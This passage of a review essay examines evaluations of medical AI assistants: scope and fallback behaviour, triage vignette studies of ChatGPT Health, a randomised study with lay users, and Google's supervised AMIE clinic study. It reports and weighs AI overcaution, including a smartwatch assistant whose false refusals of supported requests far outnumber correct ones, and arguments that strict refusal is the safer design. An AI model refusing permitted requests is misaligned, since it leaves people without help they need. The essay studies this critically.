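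Emergencies also change what counts as an error. The table counts the 402 declined messages as successes, but if the fallback reads "I can only help with appointments", 402 people with emergencies have received no help. Some of the 98 replies counted as failures might have told the user to call an ambulance. Recording only whether the system declined could therefore reward the more dangerous response, so a test for a medical setting has to examine what the reply tells the user to do.

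### Scope in conversations with patients

Keeping to scope is harder in a long conversation than in a single reply. *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could explain a radiology report to a patient without straying into diagnosis or treatment advice. Its benchmark, MedImageEdu, has 150 cases. The model answers questions, checks that the patient has understood and can have a drawing tool mark the relevant part of a scan. Another program plays the patient, with a hidden level of education and a temperament that may be angry, anxious or confused.

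All 13 models scored lower on safety and scope than on language quality. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.652 on safety and scope and 0.790 on language quality. Medical training gave no clear advantage. MedGemma 27B scored 0.444 on safety and scope, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL 32B scored 0.442. The safety and scope score also covers whether the explanation stayed faithful to the report, so not all lost marks were for leaving the permitted subject. The two scores also use different marking criteria, so the consistency of the gap between them is more informative than its exact size.

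The models scored lowest with angry patients, averaging 2.56 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24 for anxious patients and 3.23 for confused ones. A person demanding to know whether a shadow on a scan is cancer may put more pressure on a model than a polite test question would. The patients were simulated, and a language model scored the conversations. Its preferences matched those of radiologists 79.1% of the time, while the radiologists agreed with one another 85.1% of the time.

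Records from real users suggest that false refusals can be the bigger problem. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) examined six months of use of a German-language smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people. The assistant could place emergency calls, measure a pulse, set reminders and answer general questions. It gave a fallback reply when its classifier's confidence fell below a threshold, which happened for about 6–7% of requests.

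After removing duplicates and replies given partway through a dialogue, the researchers classified 3,030 utterances that had triggered the fallback:

| What the watch had heard | Share |
|---|---|
| Speech not meant for it, such as a television | 70.56% |
| A request it supported | 24.13% |
| A request it did not support | 3.40% |
| An unclear request | 1.92% |

Of the 892 utterances meant for the watch, 731 (82%) were requests it should have handled. False refusals outnumbered correct refusals of unsupported requests by about seven to one. Some false refusals began with speech recognition errors that a better definition of scope would not have fixed, such as transcribing "Puls messen" (measure pulse) as "Pultmessen" (roughly "desk measuring").

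These shares count each distinct utterance once, however often it occurred, and the researchers had to infer from a transcript what each person wanted. The data also contain only requests that reached the fallback, so they can't show how many unsupported requests the watch answered by mistake.

Small classifiers sorted these utterances better than the language models tested. The best classifier had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.852 for separating intended from unintended speech, compared with 0.818 for the best language model. The classifier was also much faster. But the language models were small, to fit the product's limits on cost and speed, so larger ones might have done better.

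### When the user has nowhere else to turn

Schneider and colleagues, like Larson and colleagues, generally prefer an unnecessary fallback to a wrong action, because the fallback only adds another turn to the conversation. They make an exception for missed emergencies, which they call highly damaging. An older person who has fallen may not be able to repeat her call for help, especially if the speech recogniser misheard the first one because she was short of breath.

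*Aletheia* makes a good case for strict refusal. Its developers expect that a small medical model would answer if a clinician asked for the dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic, for a newborn weighing 3 kg. A wrong dose could kill the baby, and it would look as authoritative as a right one. If the system refuses, the clinician at least knows they still need an answer. The developers put the refusal rule in ordinary code that runs before the model receives the text, so they can test the rule and keep it unchanged if they replace the model.

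The screen made no errors on 21 test questions, nine of which it had to refuse. This is encouraging but very little evidence, because a screen that missed a quarter of the questions it should refuse would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of catching all nine.

Strict refusal can also cause harm in the same setting. A clinic that needs this software may have no specialist to call, and the newborn still needs treatment. If the clinician works from memory after a refusal and gets the dose wrong, the software's records will still show a correct refusal. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of military questions, found that models refused few questions overall but tended to refuse high-stakes ones, such as how to handle detainees. A low overall refusal rate can therefore hide failures to help with the most important questions.

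Both sides depend on what people do after a refusal, which neither OffTopicEval nor the smartwatch study measured. UpToDate Expert AI's refusals may be tolerable because a clinician with a formulary at hand loses only a minute. Staff can care for patients whom a clinical trial's exclusion criteria keep out, but someone who uses a product at home and falls outside its legal intended use may have no staff to turn to.

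A system can decline to answer and still help. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale of refusals. At the second step, the system may decline the exact request but offer a safe alternative, while at the fifth it blocks even safe related requests or ends the conversation. A dosing screen could withhold its own calculation and open the relevant page of an approved dosing table. The smartwatch could respond to an unclear cry by asking whether to place an emergency call.

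Strict refusal is probably the safer policy for answers that could cause serious harm, provided that the refusal directs the person to other help. Including an emergency number in every fallback reply is easy and requires no understanding of the message, though people may stop noticing it. Tailoring the alternative to the message is harder, because the system has to recognise what kind of help the person needs. If the alternative is a telephone line, it also has to be staffed at night.

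## Written cases and randomised studies of advice to the public

Before sending someone to other help, a system has to judge how soon the person needs it. Researchers mainly test this judgement either by giving a system written cases and comparing its advice with doctors' answers, or by giving members of the public a system and checking what they decide to do.

### Sixty cases put to ChatGPT Health

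OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, began testing it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, including a sore throat, a growing mole and an asthma attack. The team wrote each scenario twice, once with only symptoms and history and once with added findings such as blood tests and pulse. Three physicians decided the right level of care for each of the 60 vignettes. They accepted only one level for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

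The researchers then varied whether the patient was a man or a woman, was Black or white, mentioned a friend's or relative's opinion of the symptoms, and faced an obstacle such as poor insurance or a lack of transport. This gave 16 variants of each vignette and 960 answers in all.

The tool did best on cases of middling urgency. For the vignettes with a single right answer, it chose the right level this often:

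| Right level of care | With test results and examination findings | With symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 65.6% | 4.7% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 86.2% | 67.5% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 43.8% | 53.1% |

For people who could have stayed at home, the tool over-triaged in 83 of 128 answers (64.8%). Some accounts give the rate as 35%, which is the share the tool got right. The mistake is easy to make because the paper's abstract prints the 35% next to the word "failures". Most of the over-triaged answers were one level too high, recommending a routine appointment, and the tool sent none of these patients to an emergency department.

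In the study's headline result, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%), advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. But the 64 answers came from only four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the tool made no errors in 128 answers. A reviewer for the journal remarked in the study's *Peer Review File* that the tool looks better when the two sets are combined. The combined under-triage rate would be 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the tool misses emergencies in real life, because the researchers chose the mix of cases.

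The tool's explanations for its wrong answers are more informative than the error rate. In the asthma case with test results, it noted that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but gave more weight to the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. It also recognised ketoacidosis, but called it early or mild and advised waiting for an appointment. The answers contained the relevant medical knowledge, so training on more medical text would probably not have fixed these mistakes. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that the tool fails when the danger lies in where an illness is heading rather than how it looks now.

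### Which details changed the advice

Of the four details the researchers varied, only the friend's or relative's opinion had a statistically significant effect, and only in vignettes with two acceptable levels. In those vignettes, the advice moved to a different level in 13.3% of answers when such an opinion was included and 3.3% when it was not. The reported odds ratio of 11.7 makes this effect seem more dangerous than it was, since 30 of the 32 shifts that followed an opinion stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. Some of the opinions were falsely alarming and others falsely reassuring, and 21 of all 40 shifts were towards less urgent care.

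Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the study could have missed a real difference. The data are consistent with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. In the ketoacidosis vignette with test results, the tool under-triaged white patients in one of eight answers and Black patients in four of eight. With so few answers, chance could easily produce that gap.

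Test results changed the advice far more than any of these. Across the vignettes with one right answer, accuracy was 77.9% with test results and 54.6% without. A young man with a sore throat and a slight fever was correctly advised to stay at home in all 16 answers when the case included a negative strep test, but was told to see a doctor in 13 of 16 when it did not. Some caution is reasonable when a fact is missing, but people at home rarely have a strep test or a blood count. For minor illnesses, the right-hand column of the table is therefore closer to what they would get. It shows that the tool correctly advised staying at home in 3 of 64 answers.

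### The crisis banner

ChatGPT Health could also show a "Help is available" banner linking to a suicide and crisis line. In one vignette, a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only his symptoms, but in none when it also contained normal blood results, which have no bearing on whether he needs a crisis line.

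The researchers then tested further scenarios, for a total of 14 vignettes and 224 answers. The banner appeared at least once in four vignettes and never in the other ten. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher, describing the alerts as inverted relative to clinical risk, because they appeared more reliably for lower-risk patients than for people who had described how they would hurt themselves.

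The supplementary tables of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* support the description "unpredictable" more strongly than "inverted". The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to people with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, and in 23 of 96 answers to people with active thoughts but no method. All 23 came from a single scenario, in which adding test results made the banner more common, whereas adding them made it less common for the 27-year-old. A developer couldn't correct this by adjusting for severity, and a user couldn't learn when to expect the banner.

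Models still handled crises unevenly in later tests. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested three chatbots on written cases about depression in older people. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 answers that needed one, Gemini in 8 and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 4.

### Did the answer format cause the errors?

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold and gave a misleading picture of real-world performance. According to Medical Economics, the company also said that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time.

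The objection has some force because the standard prompt required the tool to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. A reviewer had already complained that real patients don't write like this. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that tidy, complete cases should be easier than real ones, so real performance was unlikely to be better. But real patients can also answer questions, which the prompt kept the tool from asking.

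In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format of an evaluation affects triage results. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they sent cases directly to leading general-purpose models. Their first experiment used 17 cases of their own. For an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In an early version of the paper, the researchers concluded that natural conversation restored the models' performance.

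The researchers withdrew that general claim after a second experiment, in which they tested six models on the Mount Sinai team's 60 vignettes in their basic form. They had a language model rewrite each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two language models then converted the free-text answers into letters.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
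|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free text looked worse. Much of the difference came from converting the prose answers into the scale's letters. The models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the judges often scored this advice as the less urgent level. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage gave advice that fell between these two levels. A physician who reviewed a sample of 23 answers to various cases rated 20 as safe. In disputed cases, the physician often chose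 a level outside the range the benchmark accepted.

Some of the change may still have been in the advice itself, since the models wrote a new answer in each format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their design can't show how much. It does show that the same models can have a rate of about 50% in one format and 17% in another, so the 52% for ChatGPT Health is a poor basis for general claims about AI triage.

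However, the original strict format alone can't explain ChatGPT Health's error on the asthma vignette with test results. Under that format, the six models in the re-test chose the emergency department in 12 of 12 answers, while ChatGPT Health gave the wrong answer in 13 of 16. A more likely cause is the product's underlying model, a version of GPT-5 mini, or the way OpenAI had set it up. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Health got only one of the four emergencies wrong in their basic form. That figure understates the product's error rate, because the basic form of the asthma vignette without test results was the only one of its 16 variants that the product got right.

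That last vignette is also the hardest to judge, because the physicians disagreed about the right answer and a model can't be more accurate than their agreement allows. The six models usually placed it below the emergency level in all four formats. The reviewing physician didn't think emergency care was the only defensible answer for someone who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, but Ramaswamy and colleagues' three physicians, working from asthma guidelines, did.

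### What later written tests add

OpenAI has changed its health products since January. In June it said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for free users, performs about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). In July it announced "Health in ChatGPT", a space for sharing medical records (CBS News, 2026, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). These records could supply some of the test results that made such a difference in the Mount Sinai study, but not results for tests the user hasn't had.

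Independent tests of newer models still find under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used patients' questions about breathing problems and obtained 150 answers from each of three models.

| Model | Under-triage, all questions | Under-triage, high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% |
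| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% |

These rates are well below 52%, but they don't measure progress since January because the questions were different. Comparing the columns is more useful because it shows that all three models under-triaged more often where it would do more harm, which an average over all questions hides.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to give advice and rate its confidence. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies 23 times and gave a high confidence rating every time. Since 95.6% of all their ratings were high, the ratings were almost useless for warning users of errors. The test messages contained every fact needed for the right answer, so missing information didn't cause the errors.

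### Giving the cases to people

In all of these tests the researchers decided what to tell the system. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, left that decision to members of the public. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person up to two of ten scenarios, written in the second person ("You have a persistent headache..."). The underlying conditions ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each scenario also included irrelevant details about the person's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what was relevant.

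The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. For each scenario, participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

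When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

In this experiment, having a chatbot made no measurable difference to the action people chose and made them significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users, and it was also more likely to name serious "red flag" conditions. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

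The scoring may have exaggerated the fall from 94.9% to 34.5%. An answer counted as correct if any one of the conditions named was on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model asked for all relevant conditions can produce a longer list. The figures for choosing an action are a fairer comparison because everyone picked one of five options. On those figures, nearly half of participants would still have chosen the wrong action even if they had all given the model every fact and done exactly what it advised.

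### Three places where the conversations failed

The transcripts show that the models mentioned relevant conditions less often in conversations with people than when they had the whole scenario. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases with the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of conversations. The figures were 99.2% and 67.0% for Llama 3, and 90.8% and 73.2% for Command R+. Participants then failed to use many of the correct suggestions they received.

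The first failure was that people left facts out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of those 16, the person later added more symptoms, sometimes because the model had asked. Some people also asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model away from other explanations. Theory predicts that people who don't know which facts matter will leave some out, and participants did so even though they all had the full text on the screen.

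The models also misread what people wrote. One expanded on the words "Saudi Arabia", a minor detail of the scenario. Another recommended an incomplete US telephone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation with someone in Britain. Two participants described the brain bleed in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A person who gets the second answer cannot know that slightly different wording would have produced the first. All three models had broad training and fluent English, so these errors are evidence against the idea that general language ability is enough for safe conversation about health.

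The third failure came when participants had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Confidence is a poor reason to believe a chatbot, because those in the psychiatric test were highly confident about every emergency they missed.

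Some conversations went well, including a few in which participants corrected the model after a mistake. An ordinary user can therefore sometimes check a system's output, as a physician did for MYCIN, but the average results give developers no reason to count on this.

### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested were far behind the best available when the paper appeared in February 2026. Better models should make fewer mistakes like the Australian telephone number. They may also ask more questions. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' free-text tests, 37% of answers from the 2026 models asked the patient a question, and 60% gave advice that depended on facts the model didn't have, such as a glucose reading. These percentages are approximate because they come from keyword searches.

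A more capable model can't fix every failure. Asking the user a question helps only if they answer it correctly, and long conversations also reduce the model's accuracy. The user still has to recognise the best suggestion and act on it. A model might help by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list, but a wrong recommendation would then be more persuasive too.

Bean and colleagues' results are a further reason not to rely on tests without people to predict how well people will do with a model. They compared their participants' scores with the models' scores on examination questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%. They also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated users chose the right action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both better than the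 real users. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated users were either always right or always wrong about what to do, while real people varied. How hard a condition was for simulated users had no relationship to how hard it was for real people.

That finding weakens some of the evidence from simulated conversations, including the gains Abbasian and colleagues' intermediary made by questioning simulated patients. Simulated users are still useful for finding mistakes that a model makes on its own, such as failing to revise an early answer.

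### Tools built for triage

Systems designed only for triage have a longer record with real patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the tools. In one study, researchers individually reviewed 21 critical assessments and found none in which the tool had put a patient's safety at risk.

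The review's rates for the purpose-built tools mostly cover assessments of every level of urgency, while ChatGPT Health's 52% covers emergencies alone. Over all its vignettes with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 9.0% and over-triaged 24.8%, both within the ranges for the purpose-built tools. This removes most of those tools' apparent safety advantage, but it doesn't establish that the systems are equally good, because the patients and definitions differed.

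The evidence on harm is only partly reassuring. The study with a 17.2% under-triage rate covered 877 assessments, and another covered 126. Studies of that size can easily miss a death that happens once in several thousand uses. In a third study, of a tool used during the COVID-19 pandemic, 53% of the patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some of them may not have needed to go, and others may have ignored correct advice. The tool's output alone doesn't show which patients belong to which group.

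In a narrow task, the designer controls the questions, which has the same strengths and limits as any careful form. The designer can also choose a scale of urgency that suits the decision, with a "today" option between the emergency department and the next two days.

A developer can use instructions to give a general-purpose model some of the same discipline. In a small extension of their study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to reason like a front-line clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient needs care. GPT-5.3 Instant then chose an acceptable level for 90.0% of the 60 vignettes and GPT-5.4 for 88.3%, the best results in the paper. Each result comes from a single run, and two Claude models did slightly worse when they also used extended reasoning, mainly because they over-triaged more. Still, the instructions are easy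 to add, and they address the mistake in the ketoacidosis case, where ChatGPT Health took "mild" to mean that the patient could wait.

### Why the methods disagree

The same broad family of models can look excellent, mediocre or dangerous in these studies, mostly because the studies differ in who supplies the facts and who acts on the answer.

| Method | Who chooses the facts | Can the system ask a question? | Who makes the decision |
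|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette with a forced letter | Researcher | No | The system |
| Vignette with a free-text answer | Researcher | Yes, but nobody replies | A judge who converts the answer to a level |
| Simulated user | Another model | Yes | The other model |
| Randomised study with scenarios | A person reading about a case | Yes | The same person |
| Study of a tool in use | A patient | Yes | The patient |

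Written cases that must be answered with a single letter are good for exposing a particular weakness, because researchers can change one detail and keep everything else the same. That is how they found that normal blood results could stop the crisis banner from appearing. Such cases are a poor way to estimate harm, because they leave out questions that might have saved the patient, as well as misunderstandings that might have endangered him.

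*CARE-Bench* (2026) proposes giving the system a case in stages, as a patient might reveal it, and checking whether the advice changes when it should, which a single message can't test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want a similar test in which researchers write the patient's replies in advance, so that the model's questions get answers. Either method could show whether ChatGPT Health would have sent the asthma patient to hospital after one more question, but not whether a real patient would have answered that question accurately.

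Bean and colleagues' study is the closest of these to everyday chatbot use, because people chose their own words and then had to decide. It still differs from real illness in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The participants weren't in pain or frightened, and earned £2.25 whatever they decided. They could reread a clear description of their symptoms, which sick people can't do. But a sick person can notice a new symptom, press on the sore place or say how today differs from yesterday. Someone worried about her own chest pain will also probably read the reply more carefully than a volunteer reading about someone else's.

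In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, compared the studies by Bean and colleagues and by Ramaswamy and colleagues. He argues that the decisive test for these systems will be triage in real situations, where he thinks human clinicians currently do better. For a system that people use on their own, such a test would have to follow them after the conversation ends, because advice to go to hospital helps only if they act on it.

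## Supervised systems observed in real clinics

Between April and November 2025, an experimental Google chatbot called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviewed patients at a primary care practice in Boston about the complaints that had led them to book an appointment. Researchers checked the patients' records eight weeks after their visits to compare AMIE's suggestions with the eventual diagnoses. A doctor watched each conversation as it happened and another clinician saw the patient afterwards, so the results describe AMIE working with both rather than patients using it alone.

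### How the Boston study worked

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) reported the first results in a March preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. The practice belongs to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and has about 40,000 patients. It uses "urgent care" to mean a prompt visit for a new problem that isn't an emergency. Up to five days before such a visit, the patient logged in from a computer and exchanged typed messages with AMIE.

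AMIE has a narrow remit. Its developers built it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, without medical fine-tuning. They specialised it with prompts and with software that keeps a running patient summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a note of missing facts. News accounts can suggest otherwise; Báo Mới's *Thử nghiệm chatbot AI hỗ trợ bác sĩ*, for example, describes AMIE as specially trained for clinical reasoning.

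AMIE controls the conversation more than an ordinary chatbot does. It asks about the main complaint, then chooses further questions based on the diagnoses it is considering. Before giving an assessment, it summarizes its understanding of the case so that the patient can correct it, an example of what Clark and Brennan call grounding. It then lists possible diagnoses and, if asked, next steps, all for the patient to discuss with a doctor.

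Seven internal medicine physicians took turns supervising, watching the patient's screen over a video call with their own cameras off. They had instructions to stop a conversation if they had an immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else, if the AI caused serious distress, if they saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After each conversation, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The clinician due to see the patient then received a transcript and a summary.

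After 50 conversations, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash because the software had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the results combine two versions of the system.

Accounts of the study give different numbers of patients because they use counts from different stages. Of the 114 patients who began a conversation, seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the protocol, five because the system failed, and two because they turned out to meet an exclusion criterion. That left the 100 in the preprint's headline. Two of these missed their appointments, one because she was outside Massachusetts on the day of her video visit, which state law did not allow, and the other because of recovery. The analysis needed both the conversation and the visit, so it covers 98 patients, the number most reports gave when *The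 Lancet* published the study in October 2026.

### No stops, but several corrections

No supervisor stopped a conversation for any of the four reasons. Supervisors corrected or added to some conversations, and the preprint describes three cases. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming, and the supervisor corrected the date.

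The count is higher in reports of the published version. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the researchers flagged one hallucination (a statement the model made up) and provided clinical clarification in five cases. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* describes those five as cases where supervisors added missing clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives the total as "as many as six" conversations, presumably because the hallucination and one of the clarifications may have occurred in the same conversation. The rate is 3 in 100 in the preprint and 5 or 6 in 98 (5.1% or 6.1%) in the later reports. With so few cases, even six corrections would be compatible with a true rate from roughly 2% to 13%.

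Two of the three cases in the preprint concerned emergencies, which ChatGPT Health and other chatbots handled unreliably in written tests. In both, the supervisor evidently thought the conversation had left an important question open. The first patient turned out to be safe, but it was the supervisor who established this.

The talk after each conversation also made stops less likely, because a supervisor who noticed an omission could let the patient finish and deal with it minutes later. Zero stops therefore means only that no problem seemed to need an immediate interruption. It doesn't show how often patients would have left with a wrong or incomplete impression without a supervisor.

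Supervisors could also miss effects that appeared later. One clinician rated AMIE's contribution "somewhat harmful". TechTarget reports that a patient seemed to become more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possible diagnosis, and Libnanews' *AMIE* identifies this as the case with the harmful rating. AMIE may have been right to include lymphoma, and a doctor might have thought of it too, but a doctor can decide when and how to mention it. An earlier version of AMIE, tested only in simulations, collected the patient's history and gave its assessment only to a supervising doctor.

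### How much can zero events prove?

A clean record over 98 conversations is compatible with a wide range of true rates. If each conversation has a probability p of leading to a stop, the probability of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 98, this gives 3.0%. Statisticians often use the shortcut 3/n, known as the rule of three, which gives almost the same answer.

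| Conversations without a stop | Upper 95% limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8%, or 1 in 17 |
| 98 | 3.0%, or 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or about 1 in 330 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row applies roughly to each of AMIE's two versions taken separately.

The true rate could be far below the limit, but a small study can't distinguish a very safe system from a moderately safe one. The chance of seeing no events in 98 conversations would be 91% if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, and still 37% if it were 1 in 100. In a service with a million conversations a year, those rates would mean 1,000 and 10,000 events.

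Showing that the event rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations with no events, or about 47,000 with one. The Boston study completed 100 conversations in eight months, so at that pace it would need 200 years to reach 30,000. A large service could hold that many quickly, but it would struggle to find enough doctors to watch them all.

These calculations assume that every conversation carries the same risk and that one event doesn't make another more likely. The first assumption is false if the two versions of the model differ in safety or if risk varies between patients. The calculations also assume that supervisors recognised every event. If supervisors recognised only half, the limit of 3% would become about 6%.

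The limit also applies only to similar patients in similar conditions. Brodeur and colleagues point out that patients knew a doctor was watching, which may have changed their behaviour. Someone at home might argue with AMIE or cite a website that contradicts it, and such pressure can make a model's answers less safe. The 3% is a limit on the rate of stops, not injuries, since a patient could be injured without a stop and a stop could prevent an injury.

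### The patients AMIE did not see

The researchers limited the study to patients for whom the risk seemed manageable. Some restrictions came from the hospital's ethics board, some from gaps in earlier testing and some from the equipment.

| Group left out | How or why | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| People who needed emergency care | Clinic triage staff had already screened them out | Whether AMIE would recognise a real emergency and send the patient to hospital |
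| Patients known to be pregnant | The ethics board's constraints | How AMIE handles complaints whose causes or risks change in pregnancy |
| Patients with a mental health complaint | Earlier simulations had not validated AMIE for these | How it responds to someone in a psychiatric crisis |
| Patients whose record did not list English as their main language | Entry requirement | How well it understands patients who write in other languages or in a second language |
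| Patients coming for a follow-up | The study covered only new complaints | How it handles a problem when much of the history is in earlier visits |
| People without a laptop or desktop computer | Supervisors needed to see the patient's screen | How it performs with people who type on a phone |

The trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces, contains the same restriction to new complaints. Patients also had to be adults who were already registered with the practice and were coming about a single problem.

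Because of these exclusions, a clinic that adopted AMIE based on this study would have evidence only for patients who met the entry requirements, and it would need some way to keep the others out. In Boston, people did most of this work. Triage staff looked for emergencies, and a research coordinator screened patients daily before inviting them.

Even so, two of the 114 patients who began a conversation went outside the scope, one because of pregnancy and one because of a mental health concern. In both cases, the reason the clinic had recorded for the visit differed from what the patient wanted to discuss. This is direct evidence that everyday users stray outside the scope even after staff have checked why they are coming. Two in 114 is 1.8%, though the true share could be well below 1% or as high as 6%. A clinic couldn't rely on its booking records to prevent these cases.

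Participants were also younger than the clinic's usual patients. People over 60 made more than half of urgent care visits during the study, but only 39% of participants gave their age as 50 or older. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed longer conversations, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had long medication lists and complicated histories. These patients probably have the most context that they could fail to mention, so a study with more of them would be a harder test.

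### Diagnoses, plans and missing context

Three internists reviewed each patient's record and agreed on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. Two of them then looked for that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in AMIE's list.

| Position in AMIE's list | Patients, out of 98 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 56% |
| Among the first three | 73 | 75% |
| Among the first seven | 88 | 90% |

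The 90% in most headlines means the right answer was somewhere in a list of up to seven. A list like that can help a doctor who can examine the patient and order tests. It is less useful to a patient alone, who may not be able to pick out the right answer, as Bean and colleagues found.

In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. The diagnosis rested instead on the judgement of clinicians, some of whom had read AMIE's list before seeing the patient. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses used to judge its accuracy. Its accuracy tended to be higher in these 52 cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not statistically significant and may only mean that the 52 cases were easier.

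The researchers also compared AMIE with the clinicians who saw the patients. Eight physicians, three for each case, rated both sets of diagnoses and treatment plans without being told which were AMIE's. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans. With 98 cases, that doesn't establish that AMIE and the clinicians were equally good. The blinding was also imperfect, since the raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of the times they guessed.

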